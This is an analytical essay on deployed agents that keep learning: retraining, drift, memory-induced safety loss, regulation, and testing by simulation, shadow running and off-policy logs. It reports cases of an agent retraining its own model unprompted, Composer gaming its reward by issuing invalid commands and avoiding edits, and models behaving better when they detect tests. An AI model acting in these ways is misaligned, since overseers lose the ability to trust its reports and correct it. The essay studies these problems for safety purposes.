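Behdin and colleagues argue that agents should never stop learning if they still receive a trustworthy reward signal after release and the world is too complex for them to reach the best possible policy with their capacity and resources. A program that has solved checkers can stop, since more experience wouldn't improve its play. The argument also doesn't cover a robot vacuum cleaner in a private home, because the robot gets feedback only occasionally.

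They name four sources of change after release:

- The agent's own actions alter its surroundings. If the purchasing agent always buys from A, A may notice and raise its prices.
- The surroundings change for other reasons, such as seasons, worn-out machinery and new regulations.
- The goals change, for example when the office decides to pay more for recycled paper. The agent can learn this only after somebody changes the reward.
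- Situations arise that training never contained, including rare disasters that the agent wrongly treats as impossible.

Companies often deal with such changes by retraining periodically. They freeze a policy, let its performance decline to a preset limit, and then train a new version. Behdin and colleagues accept that this is a form of adaptation, but object that people decide when and how the agent changes, so it loses performance between rounds and can improve only as far as human knowledge allows. In their experiment with a simulated pendulum whose joint slowly rusted, a fixed policy failed as friction built up, while an agent that kept learning maintained its performance. This result is stronger evidence against never updating a policy than against retraining it often.

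Their two main commercial examples are Lyft and Cursor Tab. Each match Lyft makes moves a driver to another part of the city, which changes the matches possible next. According to Behdin and colleagues, the version that learned from live results added over $30 million a year in revenue and shortened waiting times. It learned by updating its estimates of what matches were worth, a much narrower change than rewriting the weights or instructions of a general-purpose agent.

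Cursor reported in September 2025 that its new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so programmers benefited mostly from getting fewer unwanted suggestions. Because the figures only compare a new model with an old one, they don't show how much the cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours improves on slower retraining with the same kind of data. Behdin and colleagues point out that the training method requires short cycles, since it needs responses to the current version and each update makes earlier responses stale.

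### Standing still is not safe, but is learning?

A common objection is that a fixed policy is safer because developers can test it thoroughly before release. Behdin and colleagues reply that because the world changes, a fixed policy either becomes unsafe or needs people to intervene, and both carry risks.

This reply shows that keeping the agent's policy fixed is not safe, but it doesn't show that learning is any safer. An agent can learn harmful behaviour faster than changes in the world make a fixed policy harmful. The argument also depends on a reward that people can trust. If the reward leaves out a harm, such as supplier B's sale of staff addresses, a learning agent may give B a growing share of the orders, while a frozen one wouldn't.

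Behdin and colleagues advise companies to monitor a learning agent continuously and keep a fallback policy ready, because they don't treat learning as safe by itself. They aim to make "adaptation safer than stagnation", and whether a company has achieved that depends on its monitoring. Besides an agent that learns on its own and one that never changes, a third option is a frozen agent that people update regularly.

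### Tests that go out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) makes the case against learning during deployment. Developers today usually train a language model, freeze it, test it and release it, so testers examine the same model that people will use, and their results hold until the next version. If the model learns from its users, the results describe only an earlier version of it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) makes the same point about agents that modify themselves, because a certificate for an agent's current policy doesn't cover the policies it will produce later.

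The Oxford essay describes how this could happen to a coding assistant without an attack. Users sometimes object when the assistant refuses a request, and most of them have a legitimate reason. An assistant that learns from what satisfies users will learn that an objection usually means it should comply, and over thousands of conversations it will refuse less and less. It might also learn to recognise the style of a safety test and behave more carefully during one.

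Frequent updates also limit what anyone can learn from the agent's record. Suppose an office handles 1,000 tasks a day and its agent changes every five hours. Each version completes about 208 tasks. Even if all of them succeed, by the 3/n rule the office can rule out only failure rates above roughly 1.4% for that version. It can count the records of earlier versions only if it has reason to think the updates did not change the relevant behaviour.

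The essay sharply distinguishes what an agent learns in its weights from what it stores in memory. If an agent retrieves a harmful document, people can delete it, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. This difference matters more for repair than for prevention, because recent experiments show that agents can become much less safe through memory alone.

### What agents learned from harmless work

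Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested a coding agent built on the language model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on a set of ordinary software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies for later use, while the model's weights stayed the same. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% when it could see them, and the share of requests on which it did the harmful task rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

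The decline can be gradual or sudden. When Shao and colleagues trained models on problems the models had made up themselves, safety fell gradually. A simulated customer-service agent with a memory stayed safe for about 50 rounds, then became unsafe by round 60. In between, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. One lucky result was apparently enough to make it unsafe, though the timing means little because this was a single run with ten test questions at each check. A purchasing agent could make the same kind of mistake if B happened to deliver early after an unnecessary prepayment.

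Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, give better evidence about the cause. Their agents stored experience from harmless tasks only. Safety got worse for all seven models on all three benchmarks when agents drew on experience collected beforehand. The researchers also let agents collect experience as they worked, and compared the results with a control in which they replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the share of harmful requests that web-browsing agents carried out:

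| Model | No experience | With experience | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The control rules out the explanation that longer inputs merely distracted the models. When Zhao and colleagues read the cases that had changed from safe to unsafe, they found that most of the retrieved notes described how to carry out steps. Instructions for lighting a stove, for example, are harmless in a note about cooking but dangerous in other circumstances. The notes didn't cover when to stop, and retrieving more of them made the agent less safe.

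A log of successful trials is also a set of notes on how to do things, so an agent that reads its own log may become more ready to act, even if every trial was harmless.

Simple remedies only partly helped. Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Zhao and colleagues added records of refusals to the memory. This largely stopped the rise in harmful behaviour, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

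### An agent that retrained its own model

In these experiments, researchers had set up the learning. In September 2026, *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, from the AI security company Irregular, described an agent that started learning without being asked. One copy of a language model powered a program that translated plain requests into an invented query language, and another copy of the same model powered a coding agent that maintained the program. The program got every test query wrong. The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect results and asked it to make the system handle the queries correctly.

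The agent traced the problem to the shared model, trained it further and put the new version into service, though nobody had told it to train anything. This changed both the program and all future copies of the agent. In further experiments, an updated model reproduced sensitive information without access to the original source, and an agent's retraining removed a refusal the model had learned earlier.

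Irregular had given the agent the weights, the training tools and a way to release a new model, and retraining is a sensible fix for a model that doesn't know a language. Agents proposed retraining less often when the program's code offered an obvious fix, and they completed the whole update less reliably than they proposed it. Still, a team can believe its agent is frozen when nothing prevents the agent from changing itself. Freezing a policy requires withholding at least one of the permissions needed to replace it.

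### Safety that survived training

Not all later training removes safe behaviour. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four small models on ToolEmu, the benchmark of simulated tools in which innocent requests carry hidden risks. The training showed each model pairs of attempts at a task and adjusted it towards the better one. Some models learned from safety scores, some from helpfulness scores, and some from safety first and helpfulness afterwards. Plaut measured how much of the safety training survived as

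(S₁₂ − S₂) / (S₁ − S₂),

where S₁ is the safety score after safety training alone, S₂ the score after helpfulness training alone, and S₁₂ the score after both in that order. A value of 0 means that the helpfulness training erased the safety gains, and 1 means that it left them intact. The average was 0.84, and the results for individual models ranged from 0.64 to 1.05.

The experiment differs from those on memory in several ways. ToolEmu mostly tests whether an agent acts carefully on legitimate requests, while the coding agent had to refuse harmful ones. Plaut also trained the models once on selected examples, rather than letting them learn from whatever happened during their work. The study used one training method and one benchmark, and Plaut hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was weak. It shows that deliberate safety training can withstand a later round of training with a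 different aim, but it provides little evidence about how an agent would behave after rewriting its memory every day for a year.

The safeguards around an agent can learn while the agent stays fixed. In *SafeCoEvo*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) froze the model that did the work and added two adjustable safeguards. One is a set of written instructions, memories and permissions, which the system revises after every task. The other is a smaller model that judges whether an action is dangerous and is updated less often. The researchers ran 1,024 tasks in a fixed order, and the safeguards could learn only from earlier ones.

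With the full system, 14.0% of tasks ended in an unsafe outcome and 76.1% succeeded, compared with 24.1% and 63.9% for the best rival method. When Cheng and colleagues kept their own safeguards fixed, 28.4% of outcomes were unsafe and only 43.8% of tasks succeeded.

Memory made agents safer here but less safe in Shao and Zhao's experiments, probably because of what the agents remembered. The coding agent stored ways to finish tasks, while these safeguards stored lessons from feedback about safety. The benchmark supplied that feedback after every task, but an agent working in an office has no such source. A rate of one unsafe outcome in seven tasks is also far too high for an agent with access to a bank account.

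### Explore, log, review, update

A team can combine exploration with slower, supervised learning. For the purchasing agent, the procedure could look like this:

1. The agent places trial orders within fixed limits, and its policy stays frozen.
2. The results go into a log that the agent can't read.
3. People examine the log and decide whether to change the agent, its surroundings or nothing. If the agent overpays, a new limit at the bank may be a better repair than new training.
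4. If the agent needs to change, engineers prepare an update and run it through a gate, which is a set of tests it must pass before release. The tests include the fault just found, older faults and cases the engineers didn't use in preparing the update.
5. The new version handles a small share of the orders at first, while the old one stays ready.
6. If results get worse, the team rolls back, which means restoring the old version.

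OpenAI did something similar when it paused its long-running model and restored access only after adding safeguards.

Checking an updated agent before release can be fast when software does most of the testing. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor updates its coding agent, Composer. Cursor collects users' reactions to the current version, turns them into rewards, adjusts the weights, and releases the new version if a series of tests shows no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours. In a live comparison, 2.28% more of the improved agent's edits stayed in users' code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

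Composer also learned to exploit mistakes in the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Engineers monitoring the agent noticed that it was making fewer edits and corrected the reward. The release tests had apparently not been enough to prevent the habit.

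Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with, and that each trick works like a bug report. This is an advantage of learning in live use, but it applies only to what users notice and care about.

### What the gate costs

Review takes time, and the agent goes on using an outdated policy until it is finished. Let P be the number of days between updates, D the number of days a review takes, and K its cost. Suppose that each day of age makes the agent's choices cost the office another r dollars a day. The average daily cost is then

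K/P + r · (D + P/2).

The first term is the cost of reviews, and the second is the cost of outdated choices. The total is lowest when P = √(2K/r). If a review costs $400 and takes five days, and r is $2, the office should update every 20 days, at an average cost of $50 a day. Daily updates would cost $411 a day, mostly for reviews, and yearly updates about $376 a day, mostly from outdated choices. Where the world changes quickly, r is larger and the best interval is shorter, which strengthens the case for automatic tests.

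The formula leaves out the harm done by bad updates that pass. Suppose one proposal in ten is harmful and the gate lets through one in 20 of the harmful ones. One proposal in 200 then does damage. This happens about once in 17 years with one proposal a month, but about every 40 days with five a day. A company that speeds up its updates therefore has to improve its tests to keep the same level of risk.

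### Where review fails

Small losses can accumulate without any single update looking bad. If a team accepts every version that refuses at least 99% as many harmful requests as the one before, 50 updates can bring refusals down to 61% of the original level. The team can prevent this by comparing each version with the one it first tested thoroughly. An essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests a similar rule, called a drift bound, under which a model would be evaluated again if it moved beyond a measurable distance from its tested state. The essay also recommends logging what the model has learned and checking whether the internal mechanisms behind its refusals are still there, but acknowledges that such tools are not yet mature.

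Reviewers may also approve an update just because it works. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that draws on 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn that showing an update is useful does not justify applying it more widely. For example, "Pay B in advance" may be a good rule for one urgent order but a bad one if the agent extends it to every supplier. Because the rule's content is the same in both cases, a reviewer has to ask where the agent will apply it as well as whether it helped.

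Rolling back a change may not remove all of its effects. Suppose the agent notes that B is reliable, turns the note into a purchasing routine and shares it with agents in three other offices. Deleting the note leaves four copies of the routine in place. Chen and colleagues say that a recovery has to cover every place where the bad influence could become active again. They found little research that tests this after an agent resumes learning. A team therefore needs a record of what each change led to.

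### What to learn and what to fix

A team also has to decide which parts of an agent's behaviour may change at all. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, a paper from November 2026, study this with a mathematical model. An agent keeps meeting a situation in which it can either complete its task or follow a rule of conduct, and it learns by counting how often each choice was the one rewarded. At first it works among people who always reward following the rule. Then it moves to a setting that rewards only completing the task. If it met the situation h times among people and has met it n times since, its probability of breaking the rule is

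(1 + n) / (2 + h + n),

assuming that it began with no preference. After 100 encounters with people, it takes another 100 in the new setting before the agent breaks the rule half the time. But the first violation is more likely than not to come within 12. With 1,000 encounters among people, the figures are 1,000 and 37. Longer experience therefore protects an agent's general tendency much better than it prevents the first violation. With M copies at work, the first violation by any of them comes about √M times sooner.

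Agents that forget are easier to corrupt. If each new encounter moves the agent's probability 10% of the way towards the latest result, seven encounters in the new setting reverse its behaviour, no matter how long it worked among people. Forgetting helps an agent track things that change, such as prices, but it is bad for rules of conduct. The paper's experiments with small neural networks showed a similar pattern. A network that kept training on its whole history broke the rule 12% of the time after 21 encounters per situation with the new rewards. Networks that trained only on their latest observation broke it more than 97% of the time after an average of 3.5 encounters per situation.

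A hard prohibition can't erode, but the agent also can't discover that the prohibition was a mistake. Brennan and colleagues recommend building in a rule when designers are sure of it, especially if one violation could end the whole deployment, and letting the agent learn where people's judgements are uncertain or may change. By this standard, the purchasing agent could learn prices, delivery times and which supplier suits which product. The spending limit and the bans on giving out staff addresses and retraining its own model should stay fixed. A permanent ban on supplier B would be a poor choice, since B has already improved once.

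The model assumes that the agent always sees correctly which choice people reward. It also gives the agent only two choices and leaves out asking for help, which is often the best option when a rule is in doubt. Its numbers therefore illustrate how learned rules can fail, but they are not reliable forecasts for a language model.

### Rules for systems that keep learning

According to the Oxford essay, current regulation assumes a clear line between developing a system and using it. The European Union's AI Act makes some provision for systems that keep learning while in use. That provision applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that selects job applicants, and probably not to an agent that buys office paper.

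Article 15 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. For example, hiring software might reject most applicants from one town, receive no evidence about how they would have performed, and become more confident in rejecting them.

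Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system normally requires a new conformity assessment, the check that the system must pass before it goes on the market. For systems that keep learning, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The Act as passed in 2024 scheduled the high-risk rules to take effect in August 2026, or in August 2027 for systems that are part of a regulated product such as a medical device. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

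The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022, and in December 2024 the FDA issued final guidance for devices that use AI. In the plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. The plan can include updates that the device installs automatically.

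Both arrangements suit improvements that a company can foresee, such as regular retraining on new scans from the same kind of scanner. They are less suited to repairing failures found through exploration, because a company can't describe in advance how to fix a fault it hasn't found. It can still commit to a testing procedure and to limits on every update. But a repair that goes beyond the approved plan may need a new assessment, so the faults that were hardest to foresee could take the longest to fix.

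## Could simulation, logs or passive monitoring find the same failures?

An order from supplier B costs money and may go wrong, so the office should first check whether it can learn the same thing without placing one. It could test the purchasing agent in a simulator, run a new policy beside the old one without letting it buy anything, or study records of past orders. All three are safer than a real trial, but each misses different things.

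### What a simulator leaves out

An agent can go bankrupt a thousand times in a simulator without losing any real money. Simulation is therefore useful for finding traps, which are too harmful to try for real, and rare faults, which can take millions of trials to find. A simulator has to supply both the situations the agent meets and the consequences of its actions. The simulation gap is the difference between these and their real-world counterparts.

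Despite the gap, a simulator can reveal faults in the agent. If someone programs a simulated supplier to deliver 60% of each order, the office can see that its agent never counts the boxes. But the simulator can't reveal that the real supplier B delivers 60%, because it contains only what somebody knew or guessed about B. A policy can also learn behaviors that work only in the simulator. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of driving models, leaves out tests in the simulator CARLA for this reason. CARLA has game-like images and only a few scripted scenes.

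Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI measured the gap between simulated and real behaviour for language models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a newer model write the next reply. A language model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the newer model's release, the researchers compared these forecasts with its behaviour in real use.

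Replay predicted large changes well. Among kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. An automated review of the replayed conversations would also have exposed a failure nobody had listed before GPT-5.1 was released: the model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. But for GPT-5.4, across all 20 categories, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

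The largest error concerned the same calculator habit. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test environment and the real one. The researchers mainly suspect the software that ran the model, and they have since changed that software. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

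Replay is harder for agents that use tools, because each step depends on files, accounts and websites that may have changed since. Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tools' responses. This model could consult the original record, the code as it stood at the time and examples of past responses, and had read-only access to network services. Another model tried to tell simulated runs from real ones and was right only about half the time. But the original record helps less when the new model takes a very different path from the old one, as an agent that explores often will.

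### Generating tests automatically

A program can also invent situations that nobody has met yet. VERA, which Feng, Lin and colleagues presented in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (July 2026), does this in three stages:

1. It searches the research literature for kinds of harm, methods of attack and settings in which agents work. About 800 papers yielded 124 kinds of harm, 77 methods and 30 settings.
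2. It combines one item from each list into a concrete goal, such as getting an agent to reveal a password while it works on a code repository. This produced 39,078 candidate goals, from which the system built 1,600 runnable tests.
3. It runs each test in a sandbox, a closed environment with its own email, payment and messaging services. A second agent plays the user and changes its approach if the first attempt fails. When this agent reports success, a program checks whether the harm really occurred.

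The checking program examines the state of the services before the agent's own account, since an agent may do the damage and then claim to have refused. In tests of four agent systems, attacks succeeded in 90.6% of runs when the attacker controlled only the user's messages, and in 93.9% when the attacker could also tamper with tool results. These rates are for agents under determined attack, so they don't measure how often the agents fail in ordinary work.

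VERA adds a kind of harm to its list only if at least five papers or attack scenarios support it. It can therefore find new routes to known kinds of harm, but it isn't designed to find new kinds. Each test checks for only one harm, so a test for password leaks records no violation if the agent keeps the password secret but deletes the mailbox. Tests built from real incidents or injected errors have a similar limit, because they start from something somebody has already seen or imagined.

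A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that all 12 models tested could distinguish tests from real use well above chance. Replayed conversations are harder to recognise as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it flagged at least 98.9% of conventional test runs but only 5.38% of real conversations, and it flagged replayed conversations at close to the same rate as real ones.

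These tests carry little direct risk as long as the sandbox really is closed. One agent in the Cornell experiments could reach the real web, and its search through public files eventually involved campus security.

### Watching without acting

In shadow running, a new policy receives the same live inputs as the current policy and records what it would do, but only the current policy acts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this step after simulator tests and before a limited release in which the new policy handles a small share of the real work.

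In a silent trial, a hospital runs a model on current patients without using its predictions in their care. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports one for a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. The model had scored 0.90 on older images, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.50 on 523 kidneys examined in the second half of 2020 and predicted surgery for every one.

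The new patients were younger, and the share of blocked kidneys on each side had changed, but adjusting for these differences hardly helped. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and converting the new images to JPEG raised the score to about 0.85. The doctors treating the infants never saw the predictions, so the fault didn't affect their care. Nobody had listed this failure in advance, yet finding it required no exploration.

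Live inputs can also expose faults that a sandbox misses. In an experiment with robot software updates, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) found that sandbox tests caught none of the cases where the system became unstable when retrying a failed step, while shadow running reliably revealed them.

Shadow running shows what a policy would do, but not what effect its actions would have. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that lists people at risk of homelessness so that they can get help with their rent. During a year of shadow running, 22 of the 100 people on its list used homelessness services. The model had evidently found people at high risk, but this didn't show whether help with rent would have kept them housed, so the researchers planned a randomised trial to find out. Waiting also had a drawback, because by their count the model would have directed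 help to 17 people whom the existing system missed.

Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) generalise this point in *AI as an intervention*. They argue that using a medical model is an intervention, so researchers have to measure its effect on patients as well as the accuracy of its predictions.

The problem is greater for agents, because their decisions build on one another. A prediction about one kidney doesn't change the next image. Suppose, though, that the shadow policy would order 100 boxes from B on Monday, while the old policy orders them from A. On Tuesday, both policies see a full delivery from A, and the office never learns how the shadow policy would have handled a short delivery of 60 boxes from B. If the two policies agree on 99% of decisions and their disagreements are independent, they will disagree at least once in 63% of runs of 100 steps. After the first disagreement, the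 shadow policy may be responding to situations that its own decisions would not have led to.

Tests that use recorded car journeys have the same limit. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that they score a driving model in situations a human driver got into, although what matters is how the model copes with situations its own driving leads to. Such tests can still be informative. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.90 between scores on one such test and scores in simulated driving. It suggests that part of the remaining gap comes from small deviations that are harmless within the test's four seconds but build up over several minutes, as when a car misses a green light.

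### Estimating harm from old records

Old records may already contain the consequences that shadow running leaves out. Off-policy evaluation uses the records of one policy to estimate how another would have done. The basic method, inverse-propensity weighting, gives more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often than the old one did:

estimate = (1/n) · Σ [ π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ) ] · rᵢ

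The sum covers n logged decisions. In decision i, xᵢ is the situation, aᵢ the action taken and rᵢ the outcome. The old policy chose that action with probability π₀, and the new policy would choose it with probability π. If the old policy took an action one time in 50 and the new one would always take it, each recorded result of that action counts 50 times.

Suppose a log contains 100,000 decisions. The old policy normally took action A, but in a random 2% of cases it took action B in order to explore. B causes harm 1% of the time. The log then contains about 2,000 uses of B and 20 harms. To estimate the harm rate of a policy that always takes B, the office sets r to 1 for a harm and 0 otherwise:

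(20 × 50) / 100,000 = 1%.

The standard error is 0.22 percentage points, so the office can be fairly confident that the true rate lies between about 0.6% and 1.4%. With less exploration, the estimate quickly becomes less precise:

| Share of decisions that use B | Uses of B | Expected harms | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 100 | 0.10 points |
| 2% | 2,000 | 20 | 0.22 points |
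| 0.5% | 500 | 5 | 0.45 points |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1 | 1.00 point |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | No estimate |

At 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that the log contains no harm from B. With no exploration, the log contains no evidence about B. A program that applies the formula anyway will return exactly zero, because the new policy would never take any of the logged actions, so they all get zero weight. A careless reader could take this to mean that B is harmless.

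A longer log doesn't solve the problem. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that the formula is correct on average only if, in every situation, the old policy had some chance of taking each action the new one might take. Otherwise, the estimate leaves out whatever the missing actions would have contributed, which in the example is the whole 1%. If the office tried B only for paper clips, it can't use its log to estimate B's results for printers.

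Monitoring the agent's ordinary work shows only the actions that its policy chooses. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) describes the same limitation for logs.

The office must also know how likely it was to make each choice. Suppose it ordered from B only when A had sold out, and every supplier delivers late during such shortages. B would look worse than it is. Random trials with recorded probabilities avoid this distortion.

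Logs are also unlikely to reveal failures that require several unusual actions in a row. If the old policy chose B independently 2% of the time, three consecutive orders from B would occur about once in 125,000 sequences of three, and the estimate would count each one 125,000 times.

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways to handle actions that are missing from the logs. A designer can forbid them, estimate their results from similar cases, or limit how often the new policy takes them. Limiting them worked particularly well in their experiments. These methods help a company choose a policy from incomplete records, but they don't uncover the missing facts, so an estimate based on honest suppliers won't reveal that B is a fraud.

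### Better logs can cost more

Collecting the evidence in a log can cause harm, even though analysing it puts nobody at further risk. In the worked example, exploration had already caused 20 harms, far fewer than the 1,000 the office could expect if it had used B for all 100,000 decisions.

A well-chosen set of trials gives more precise estimates for the same number of decisions. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, simulated a service with 10,000 items to recommend and evaluated a policy that would show only the ten best. A log of 1,000 recommendations, drawn from the ten items that looked best on rough estimates, gave as accurate an estimate as a log of 100,000 drawn evenly from all the items.

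If the designer knows the new policy and the success rates, Douglas and colleagues show that the best log takes each action in proportion to

π(a | x) · √μ(a, x),

where μ is the action's probability of success. The same mathematics applies if the outcome is a harm instead of a success. Suppose the new policy would use two actions equally often, and one causes harm four times as often as the other. The most precise estimate then requires logging the more dangerous action twice as often. An office that wants to limit harm may have to accept a less precise estimate.

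Douglas and colleagues find that giving every action the same probability minimises the worst-case error when the designer knows neither the new policy nor the success rates. This is another reason to keep some trials random, within safe limits.

### What only a real trial can show

Many failures can be found without real exploration. Researchers discovered in a video game that the CoinRun agent had learned the wrong goal, and the hospital found its file-format problem without letting the model influence treatment. The failures that do require real exploration depend on consequences no simulator models and on actions no log contains.

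For example, a simulator built last year still shows the backup account with supplier B as open, although it has since closed. In shadow running, a new policy may propose an order from B, but nobody sends it, so nobody sees B reject it. If the agent has bought only from A since the account closed, the log doesn't contain a rejected order either. A small order to B would reveal that the account is closed.

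The trial order could also cause the harm the office wants to find. Williams and colleagues kept their unreleased model from acting directly on live systems because it might have leaked information or done damage during the test. The office can keep the order small, but then it doesn't learn what happens when the agent prepays for a year's supply.

A real trial can make the safer methods more useful. If B delivers too few boxes, the office can add short deliveries to its simulator and check every later version of the agent against them. If the office also places its trial orders at random and records the probabilities, it can use the log to evaluate new policies without placing more orders, until B changes again.
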